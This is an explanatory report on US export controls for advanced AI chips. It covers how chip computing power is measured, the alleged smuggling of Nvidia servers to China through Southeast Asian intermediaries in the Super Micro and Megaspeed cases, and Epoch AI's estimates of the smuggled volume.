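# Chip smuggling, Chinese AI chips and how far US export controls slow AI training

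## What the United States restricts and how computing power is counted

US export controls bar anyone from supplying the most powerful AI chips to China and some other countries without a US government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, introduced these rules in October 2022. BIS justified them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by saying that China wants advanced chips partly to train AI models that help design and use weapons, and that it aims to overtake the American military. The same chips train chatbots and coding assistants, so the controls affect all of China's AI industry.

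Chips smuggled or resold through third countries work against US export controls, as do the chips that Chinese companies, especially Huawei, make themselves. To judge how much either matters, we need to know what the rules cover and have a common unit for chips that differ widely in computing power.

### From a piece of silicon to a cluster

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor specialised for multiplying large grids of numbers and summing the results, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. The arithmetic happens on a logic die, a single piece of silicon. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to it and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, manufacturers stack memory dies on top of one another, set the stacks beside the logic die, and connect the two through thousands of tiny wires in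 a silicon base called the interposer. A logic die cannot be made much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers now put several in one package. Nvidia, the leading American designer, joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in each chip of its Blackwell generation. The word "chip" usually refers to the whole package.

Chips are rarely used alone. Nvidia sells the B300, a Blackwell chip, in an eight-chip server that has 2.1 terabytes of memory and draws about 14 kilowatts, according to Nvidia's specifications. Data centres link thousands of servers into clusters. Within a cluster, the fastest links connect smaller groups of chips, called scale-up domains, letting each group work almost as one machine. Nvidia's current racks hold 72 chips in one such domain.

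Training takes so much arithmetic that it needs clusters of chips. A run of 10^26 operations, a round figure for a large model, would take a single Nvidia H100 (a chip that first shipped in 2022) about 1,600 years at its full 8-bit speed. Twenty thousand H100s could finish in a month if they never had to wait for data, but in practice they do. Epoch AI puts frontier training, meaning the training of models that match or exceed the best of their time, at tens of thousands of chips. At that scale, the chips spend a growing share of their time passing results to one another. A workload's utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that it achieves. At a utilization of one third, the run would take 20,000 chips three months, or 60,000 chips one month.

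The controls can therefore have an effect even if some chips get through. A few hundred H100s are enough for a university laboratory or for running a finished model for customers, but a frontier developer has to connect tens of thousands with good links and keep them running for weeks.

### Which transactions need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists AI chips under entry 3A090 of its list of controlled goods. The entry covers every kind of processor above certain performance thresholds, from graphics processors to custom designs (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). It does not cover gaming chips below the main threshold. Sending a covered chip to Macau or to a country under a US arms embargo requires a licence. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China (Johnson, *Commerce moves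 to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). For most of these chips, BIS applies a "presumption of denial", meaning that it refuses the licence unless the applicant persuades it otherwise.

Since November 2023 an exporter has also needed a licence to supply any company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in one of those countries, wherever the chips are going. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated this in guidance issued on 31 May, after some exporters had perhaps hoped that a pause in enforcing other rules also covered this one. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates therefore counts as Chinese.

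US controls still apply after goods leave the United States. They cover re-exports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, where a chip changes hands or changes use within a single foreign country. A distributor in Singapore who sends a controlled server on to Shenzhen needs BIS's permission, just as an exporter in California would. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS also claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with US technology. This rule is important because TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes Nvidia's logic dies. The latest revision of the controls keeps the rule's worldwide scope, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

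Besides controlling products, BIS maintains the Entity List, which names organisations it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. Suppliers typically need a licence to send a listed organisation anything subject to US export rules, and BIS will presumably refuse it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Expanded to More Chinese, Russian, Other Entities* describes one batch of organisations added for reasons that included diverting US goods to Russia and misleading officials during checks on where goods had gone. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Commerce added Huawei to the list in 2019, three years before the general controls on AI chips.

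Some listings also restrict a chip designer's manufacturers. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, from the same law firm, explains that when BIS listed two Chinese designers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, thirteen entities in all, it required foreign factories to get a licence before delivering finished chips to them. Naming subsidiaries one by one is laborious, and a listed firm can set up new ones. BIS wrote a rule in September 2025 to cover affiliates of listed firms automatically, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027.

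### Licensed sale, smuggling, transshipment and remote access

Discussions of Chinese access to American chips often confuse four things that differ in their legal status and in where the hardware ends up. Tracing one eight-chip server through each case helps distinguish them.

If BIS grants a licence and the server goes openly to a buyer in Shanghai, that is a licensed sale. Some legal sales have needed no licence. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with the export rules at the time, and Chinese customers bought it in large quantities until BIS changed the rules in April 2025.

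If a trader instead orders the server for a company in Malaysia and then sends it to Shanghai without permission, that is smuggling. Epoch AI divides the smuggling business into diversion, which means sending goods to a destination or user other than the one declared or licensed, and resale inside China, where selling the chips is legal.

Transshipment means moving goods through a third country on the way to their real destination. It can be legal, as when a server changes ships in Busan on its way to a licensed or unrestricted customer in Tokyo. Smugglers use it heavily because the first leg looks like ordinary trade, so a rise in chip shipments to an Asian hub is a reason to ask questions but far from proof of smuggling.

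With remote access, engineers in Beijing can rent time over a network on a server in Malaysia, so no chips are shipped to China. American rules generally allowed this when Epoch AI made its smuggling estimates in April 2026, and Epoch did not count chips used this way. Since November, BIS has required a licence when the amount of computing power is large. Even a perfect count of smuggled chips would therefore understate how much American hardware Chinese developers can use.

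### The rules since 2022

BIS has revised the controls repeatedly, mostly to tighten them and twice to let particular chips through.

- On 7 October 2022 BIS imposed its first controls on advanced AI chips and on goods for Chinese supercomputers, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).
- In October 2023 BIS simplified the performance thresholds, widened the set of countries and extended the licence requirement to Chinese-owned companies abroad.
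- On 2 December 2024 it added controls on HBM, the memory that Chinese chipmakers need for their own products, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).
- In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for the H20, and in July it lifted the restriction.
- On 15 January 2026 BIS moved the more powerful H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, under the conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
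- On 19 November 2026 the rule now in force took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), with its control on remote access and a licence requirement for five more countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

Older accounts often mention the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme. BIS never enforced it, and the November rule formally repeals it. The November rule also uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" because an executive order changed the official term.

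### Total processing performance and the H100-equivalent

To draw a line between permitted and restricted chips, BIS needs a single number for a chip's power. It uses total processing performance (TPP). The legal formula is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions; each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Manufacturers count such a step as two operations, which is where the 2 comes from. With a data sheet in hand the formula becomes simpler:

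TPP = dense operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit ones, so multiplying the number of trillions by the bit length gives about 15,800 in both cases. If the results differ between bit lengths, BIS uses the highest.

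BIS counts only dense operations, which exclude the gains from sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a suitable pattern. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity. The dense figure is half that, 1,979 trillion, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Using the data sheet figure in the formula would give twice the correct TPP.

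The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of an H100's. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls under the strictest control if its performance density, which is its TPP divided by the area of its advanced logic dies in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 and a single 200-square-millimetre die has a density of 10, so the control applies. Without the density test, a designer could split one fast processor into several small ones, each under the 4,800 limit, for the customer to wire together.

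A chip's H100-equivalent (H100e) is its TPP divided by the H100's, which gives the number of H100s with the same arithmetic speed on paper. The H100e values for the B300 and Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, are as follows.

| Chip | Dense speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | H100e by TPP | H100e by 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 1 | 1 |
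| Huawei Ascend 950 | 2,000 at 4 bits | 8,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 at 4 bits | 54,000 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

The B300 figure comes from Nvidia's specification for the eight-chip server, which lists 108,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, or 13,500 trillion per chip. At 8 bits, the chip performs about 4,500 trillion, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*. Halving the length of the numbers normally doubles a chip's speed, but the B300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. The extra speed raises its TPP, which is why the last two columns disagree.

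The disagreement also affects published estimates. Epoch AI refers to TPP when it explains its H100-equivalents, but in a footnote it divides each chip's dense 8-bit speed by 1,979, which makes a B300 equal to 2.3 H100s. A B300 equals almost seven Ascend 950s by TPP and four and a half by 8-bit speed. The 8-bit conversion is probably fairer for training, since Nvidia advertises the B300 server's 4-bit speed as its performance in inference (running finished models). Legal thresholds always use TPP. The November rule's limit on remote access, 12,000,000 TPP, equals about 760 H100s or 220 B300s.

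Huawei's figure is less certain than Nvidia's because it comes from a keynote more than a year old. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) promised 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 2,000 trillion at 4 bits for both versions of the Ascend 950, which is half the TPP of an H100. The first card to carry the chip, the Atlas 350, falls short of that design figure. It is rated at 1,560 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*, which gives it a TPP of 6,240, or 0.4 of an H100.

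### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

TPP measures how fast a chip could calculate if its memory always supplied data on time, so it can overstate the usefulness of chips with slow memory. Huawei uses the same logic die in two products, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT. According to Epoch AI, the 950PR reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes per second and the 950DT at 4. On the design figures, each counts as half an H100, but Xu recommended only the 950DT for training. A stock made up mostly of 950PRs would be less useful to a developer of frontier models than its total in H100e suggests. BIS seems to have recognized this weakness in TPP. To qualify for case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

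The count also leaves out the links between chips. A thousand H100s count as 1,000 H100e whether they are in one well-built cluster or in 125 eight-chip servers owned by 125 grey-market buyers, but only the cluster could handle a large training run. This may be the measure's most serious gap for smuggled chips, because there is more public evidence about how many chips entered China than about who assembled them into what. The omission can also understate Huawei's systems, since Huawei joined 384 chips in a single scale-up domain last year, compared with 72 in Nvidia's.

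Software also affects how much work a chip does, but H100-equivalents do not account for it. Epoch AI cites a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis that ran two software packages on the same type of Nvidia rack, and so on the same number of H100-equivalents. With each user served at about the same speed, one package produced 1,920 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per second per chip, and the other produced 9,228. The test measured inference, and the nearly fivefold gap may not carry over to training. Programs reach Nvidia's chips through a layer of code named CUDA, and Huawei's through one named CANN. Epoch AI considers CANN far less mature and expects Huawei's chips to deliver less in practice than their H100-equivalents imply.

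## How restricted chips reach China through third countries

Server smuggling usually starts with an ordinary sale. Nvidia sells chips to a server maker, the server maker sells a finished machine to a customer in a country such as Malaysia, and someone then sends the machine on to China without a licence. Most of the public detail about these routes comes from American prosecutors, and the rest comes from reporters and customs records.

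These sources are not equally reliable. An indictment sets out what prosecutors believe they can prove, and the law presumes the defendants innocent. A defendant who pleads guilty admits the offence, but the plea does not settle the case against anyone else. Press investigations can point to missing chips without establishing where they went. In the largest case, against people who worked for or with the American server maker Super Micro Computer, one man has pleaded guilty, another denies the charges and two are fugitives.

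### From Nvidia to a buyer in China

Nvidia sells most of its data-centre processors through distributors and other intermediaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. At the first sale, Nvidia knows which server maker is buying but often depends on others to identify the final user. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that diversion was hard to control because the chips probably leaked from a "customer's customer's customer", as Oreskovic reported in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026).

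Nvidia sometimes checks what happens to its chips after the first sale. Epoch AI quotes a press report about a broker, calling himself William, who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so large that it triggered a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check the installation. Epoch still lists the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled into China.

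The server maker receives its order from a company outside China, or at least from one that looks unconnected to China. Some of these buyers are cloud companies with real data centres. Others do little business. In a case in Tampa, Florida, prosecutors allege that the buyer was Janford Realtor, a company that had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The server maker is probably better placed than anyone else to notice a problem at this stage, because it can compare the order with the customer's business. For example, a customer who orders a thousand eight-chip B300 servers needs about 14 megawatts to run them, and so should have a data centre with that much power. Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious of a large customer, but prosecutors allege that more senior colleagues got the shipments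 moving again.

To complete the sale, the buyer states that it will use the servers itself. This end-user statement mattered a lot because, until November 2026, a company without a Chinese parent could buy controlled servers for use in Malaysia or Singapore without a licence from BIS, which left the seller's own checks as the main safeguard. EconoTimes reports that in a Los Angeles case, the shipping papers named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and looked valid when the goods left the United States. The November rule now requires a licence for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

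The goods then cross at least two borders, and the concealed leg comes last. Servers in the Super Micro case often went from an American assembly plant to the manufacturer's own facilities in Taiwan, then to the buyer in Southeast Asia. Up to that point, the cargo matched its papers. The buyer then allegedly had a logistics company repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. In a Houston case, prosecutors allege that workers at an American warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for SANDKYAN, a brand that does not exist. Shipping through Hong Kong is not a legal way around the rules, because controlled servers need a licence to go there, as they do for the mainland.

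The freight company could notice the repacking, but the customer pays it to repack. Customs officers on the last leg could open a box, but an unmarked box gives them no obvious reason to choose it. Payments for the Super Micro servers passed through financial institutions in New York, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). A bank clerk would have seen a Southeast Asian company paying an American manufacturer for servers, as the invoices described.

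Brokers connect the shipments with buyers in China. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants, the buyer's executives and the brokers used encrypted messaging apps to agree on how many servers to order and where in China to deliver them. Chinese law allows dealers to sell the servers openly once they are in the country. According to Epoch AI, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. The people who then know most about a server's origin therefore have no legal duty to report it and a good commercial reason to keep quiet.

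American authorities and manufacturers can also catch a diversion after delivery by visiting the declared buyer and counting the servers. The Super Micro case is mainly known for how the defendants allegedly dealt with those visits.

### The Super Micro case

Super Micro, based in San Jose, California, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company, sat on its board and was its senior vice president of business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom the Justice Department calls a "fixer". Prosecutors charged each man with conspiring to violate export controls, which carries up to 20 years in prison. They also charged each with conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring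 to defraud the United States, which carry up to five years each.

According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly told executives of a Southeast Asian company, identified only as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. The servers contained H100, H200 and Blackwell-generation B200 chips, which nobody involved had a licence to send to China.

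Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically allege that at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. Press accounts often confuse the two figures. Prosecutors also allege that "most of the servers" Company-1 ordered went to China, so $510 million is a minimum for a few weeks, not an estimate for the whole scheme. Epoch AI's range for the total is from half of the $2.5 billion to all of it.

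Epoch estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips. At eight chips per server, that would be 10,000 servers at an average price of $250,000. At the same average, $510 million would buy about 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips. The real number may be somewhat lower, because the scheme was turning to the more expensive B200 by then. Even so, a few weeks of shipments could have supplied a large part of a frontier training cluster if a single developer had received them all. Prosecutors describe several brokers and customers, so the servers may well have gone to many places.

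Super Micro's compliance team grew concerned as Company-1's purchases increased, so it put holds on shipments and began audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Liaw pressed compliance staff to "speed up their compliance review" (Gulf News, *Nvidia chip diversion*, 2026). Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would appear to have enough data-centre space for its purchases.

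To keep auditors from finding the warehouse empty, the defendants allegedly set up thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas of Super Micro's machines. In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, but prosecutors allege that the real ones had already gone to China. One auditor did not do the inspection and was instead "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1 while Sun sent him photographs and videos of the replicas, according to the indictment as quoted by KEYT.

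The US Commerce Department planned its own inspection for December 2025, and prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker prepared some of the same dummies for it. Surveillance cameras recorded the two men on 18 December taking the dummies out of their boxes, using a hair dryer to loosen and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacking them in the manufacturer's boxes. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant from a law firm that represented the buyer. If the allegations are true, the $510 million of servers had already been in China for about seven months.

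On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces and broadens the earlier one. They accuse a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, of conspiring with Liaw, Chang and others, partly on behalf of a Singapore cloud company called Megaspeed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). One of Shao's companies designs parts for China's missiles and radars, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors say he financed the purchase of servers for Megaspeed and its customers, coordinated their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. Some of the alleged customers have ties to the Chinese military.

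The new indictment also describes how a blocked customer can keep buying. Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in February 2025. Prosecutors allege that Liaw then asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 Nvidia-equipped servers for Shao, and said in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed. This detail comes from Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which its newsroom produced with AI tools. The allegation covers only Liaw's request, so the servers should not be counted as delivered. Gulf News, carrying the Associated Press account, quotes a July 2025 message in which Liaw asked Shao to "quickly order 256 servers" from a new allocation. By then Nvidia had also stopped selling to Megaspeed.

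Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Chang and Shao are fugitives, and US officials believe Shao is in China. The Associated Press reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to 12 November and says it requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. His testimony could be important because he allegedly handled the dummy servers himself. He also has an incentive to help the prosecution, since his sentencing is not until September 2027.

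Super Micro is not a defendant, as it pointed out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Its chief executive, Charles Liang, says the accused men deceived the company, and its independent directors have opened an investigation. After the December indictment, Super Micro blamed "three rogue individuals" and said it had blocked Megaspeed since February 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). The holds and audits support the company's claim that its compliance staff tried to do their job. They also raise the question of why a sales executive on the board could pressure the people who were supposed to check his sales.

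### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. From its founding in 2023 until November 2025, it imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes. Bloomberg calculated this from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, and more than half of the chips were Blackwells, according to Thairath Online. When Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites, it catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, according to a Bloomberg passage quoted by Epoch AI. The difference is about 50,000 GPUs, more than a third of the imports.

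The size of the imports alone is weak evidence of smuggling. Until November 2026 Megaspeed could legally rent chips outside China to Chinese companies, and Thairath Online names Alibaba, the Chinese internet group, as one of its main clients. A company in this business would want many chips and have Chinese customers even if it smuggled none.

The shortfall is harder to explain, but it may have innocent causes. Some servers may have been in storage or in transit, at a site Nvidia did not visit, or with another company that had bought them lawfully. The two counts also used different methods, one based on shipments and the other on what inspectors found in place. Because of these doubts, Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing GPUs went to China.

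Megaspeed acquired so much Nvidia hardware by buying from other suppliers as well as from Nvidia itself. One supplier was Aivres, the American arm of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US government's blacklist. As an American company, Aivres could lawfully buy Nvidia's products and resell them within the export rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China*. The machines then went to facilities belonging to a Megaspeed subsidiary, Speedmatrix. US officials told The New York Times that those facilities either gave Chinese companies access over the internet or sent the hardware on to China. Remote access would generally have been legal at the time, but sending the hardware to China would have been illegal.

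American officials already had concerns about Megaspeed when BIS inspectors visited its Malaysian data centre in late 2024, and what the inspectors found added to them. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026), Nvidia's general counsel told lawmakers that US authorities had asked Nvidia for records about Megaspeed around the time of the visit. The authorities made a broader request in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sales list in June, and Huang has said this was because Megaspeed would not open some boxes.

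Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off, as Stanciuc reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). That would be about 23,000 GPUs at the average price of Megaspeed's earlier imports, or perhaps fewer because newer models cost more. A chip designer's ban covers its own sales, but distributors and server makers may still have stock or orders on the way. The later imports show that the ban did not stop all supply to Megaspeed, but they don't show that the chips went on to China.

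Nvidia has maintained that it found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. Huang repeated this to lawmakers in the first week of December 2026, days before the new indictment, and promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government, and it has delayed its quarterly report while it examines possible export-control violations. Megaspeed describes itself as a "legitimate and lawful business" and in November announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

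Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, who led Megaspeed until 2025, has made Nvidia's assurances harder to accept. He has acknowledged an affair with her; they are not related. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The Attorney General has said that the Justice Department has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law. The December indictment does not name Alice Huang or accuse her of wrongdoing, although a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that she is the "Owner-1" it mentions.

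Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed either. But according to Gulf News, they allege in the indictment that the company helps divert Nvidia's technology to China alongside the cloud business it claims to run. Oreskovic notes that this was apparently the first time US law enforcement had officially tied Megaspeed to chip smuggling.

The indictment does not explain where the 50,000 GPUs missing from Megaspeed's data centres went. It concerns Super Micro servers, whereas Epoch AI believed in April that Megaspeed's suppliers were Aivres and Nvidia, and that Megaspeed and Company-1 were different companies. Prosecutors could therefore prove every charge against Liaw and Shao without anyone learning where the missing GPUs are. Some of the Super Micro servers may also have gone to Megaspeed's customers without passing through its Malaysian or Indonesian imports. Until investigators publish serial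 numbers, or at least delivery records, outsiders cannot tell how far the two cases overlap.

### Smaller cases in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan

The table covers smaller cases with enough public detail to compare. The chip counts and values come from Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, except for the Taiwanese case, which EconoTimes describes. A dash means neither source gives a value.

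| Case | Route | Chips | Value | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | Florida company as the declared buyer, then China | 400 A100s | – | Criminal charges |
| Hao Global | United States to China | 1,776 H100s | – | Guilty plea |
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | Shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore | About 1,600 H100s | – | Criminal charges |
| Li Ming, Singapore | Singapore to Malaysia, then unknown | About 5,600 H100s | $140 million | Fraud charges |
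| Aperia, Singapore | Singapore to Malaysia, then unknown | About 10,000 H100s | $250 million | Fraud charges |
| Keelung, Taiwan | Taiwan to China | 74 of 130 B300 servers | – | Indictment of nine people |

The Hao Global figure is the most reliable of these, because it rests on a plea deal and the chips appear to have reached China. The table gives the status of the Janford and ALX cases at the time of the original charges. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants across five American prosecutions, including the Super Micro case, and reports that some have pleaded guilty or received a judgment. In one case, a court excluded key evidence, so a list of indictments can overstate what prosecutors will prove.

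The evidence from Singapore is less certain. Epoch's values and chip counts for Li Ming and Aperia both work out to exactly $25,000 per chip, so Epoch probably inferred the counts from the dollar values. K. Shanmugam, Singapore's minister for home affairs and law, said in March 2025 that servers made by Dell and Super Micro had gone to Malaysia, but that his government did not know for certain whether they had stayed there, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). A prosecutor in a fraud case has to show that someone deceived the supplier, which may be possible even if nobody ever finds the servers.

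Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 of the 130 servers ordered in their case entered China, which would be 592 B300s at eight chips per server. Counting all 130 servers would have overstated the smuggling by about three quarters. Estimates for larger cases could be too high for the same reason when the public knows what a suspicious company bought but not how much of it reached China.

Tom's Hardware reports that prosecutors charged a Chinese national in November 2026 over 917 allegedly smuggled servers, as Malaysia and Singapore stepped up their investigations. If each server held eight chips, the case would involve about 7,300 chips, more than the Janford, Hao Global and ALX cases combined.

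### Which schemes come to light

In these cases, a company outside mainland China buys the servers, the first shipment looks lawful, and the illegal shipment happens after the original seller has lost track of the goods. Epoch AI notes that middlemen took part in every known diversion case. Several schemes also relied on people the seller had reason to trust, such as an established distributor or, in the Super Micro case, allegedly one of the company's founders.

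Some of this pattern probably comes from how investigators and journalists find cases. Brokers are easier to discover because they need to advertise or at least talk to strangers. A Chinese technology company would leave fewer traces if it set up a foreign subsidiary under another name and bought servers through it for its own use. Epoch expects such direct smuggling to be the smaller part of the trade, but this is a judgement about schemes that attract little attention.

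American prosecutors can also get evidence about some transactions much more easily than others. The Super Micro servers often came from American assembly plants, an executive in California allegedly arranged the sales, and the money passed through New York. US controls apply equally to a server that a Taiwanese manufacturer builds and sells to an Asian distributor, but the emails, witnesses and bank records may all be abroad. So many known cases may involve American companies partly because investigators can get search warrants in the United States.

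The known cases range from a college student with six A100s to the Super Micro case, which involved about 80,000 chips. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases together account for more than four fifths of the chips on Epoch's list. Investigators may have found a greater share of the large operations than of the small ones, because a very large scheme is hard to hide once its orders exceed what any plausible data centre could hold. Or well-run operations of a similar size may remain undiscovered, in which case the list could be missing most of the trade. Adding up the known cases can't show which explanation is true.

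Cases also become public long after the shipments. Most of the servers in the March 2026 indictment were shipped in 2024 and 2025, and investigators had been looking at Megaspeed for about two years before prosecutors named it. A lack of charges over shipments in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that smuggling has stopped.

A clean inspection can be misleading. In August 2025, Super Micro's records showed 2,107 servers at Company-1, the kind of result an honest customer would also have produced. If other smugglers have used dummy servers without being recorded on camera, their buyers may still be listed in a manufacturer's files as customers who passed an audit.

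## How many chips have been smuggled

Smugglers had probably brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) of computing power into China by the end of 2025, according to the central estimate in Epoch AI's April 2026 study. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. By the study's figures, China's legal imports and domestic production together came to about 1.2 million H100e, so smuggled chips would make up about a third of the total. Across the interval, their share would range from about a fifth to more than half.

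Nobody records these chips as smuggled when they cross the border, so researchers have to extrapolate from the part of the trade that has been detected. Epoch made two estimates, one of the chips diverted abroad and one of the chips resold inside China, which should match. For each estimate, the researchers ran Monte Carlo simulations, which draw a random value for every uncertain input, calculate the total, and repeat this many times to see how widely the totals vary.

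### From known cases to a total

The diversion side of the estimate starts from the alleged smuggling cases in 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Epoch reduces this total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China. It then divides the result by a detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light, to account for undetected schemes.

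The discount has a large effect because the uncertain Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for most of the chips on the list. Counting three quarters of Super Micro's 141,000 H100e and half of Megaspeed's 111,000, the midpoints of the study's ranges, and adding about 30,000 from the smaller cases gives about 191,000. The study also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate overall, which lowers the figure to about 153,000. The table shows the total this implies at each detection rate.

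| Detection rate | Total if every alleged chip reached China (H100e) | Total after the discounts (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

This rough arithmetic comes fairly close to Epoch's simulation, which gives a median of 530,000 for the diversion side, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The simulation's median detection rate is about 25%. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% for that rate, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. The discrepancy hardly affects the central estimate, but lowering the top detection rate from 80% to 60% raises the low end of the total by a third.

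Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so the 25% figure draws on studies of other offences, which found that investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because once a chip smuggler is caught, invoices and emails reveal earlier deals. Investigators can therefore detect far more smuggling than they intercept. In June 2026 Malaysian officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). If the study's estimate for 2025 is right, almost 100 eight-chip servers entered China on an average day that year, so the seizure stopped less than a day's smuggling at that rate.

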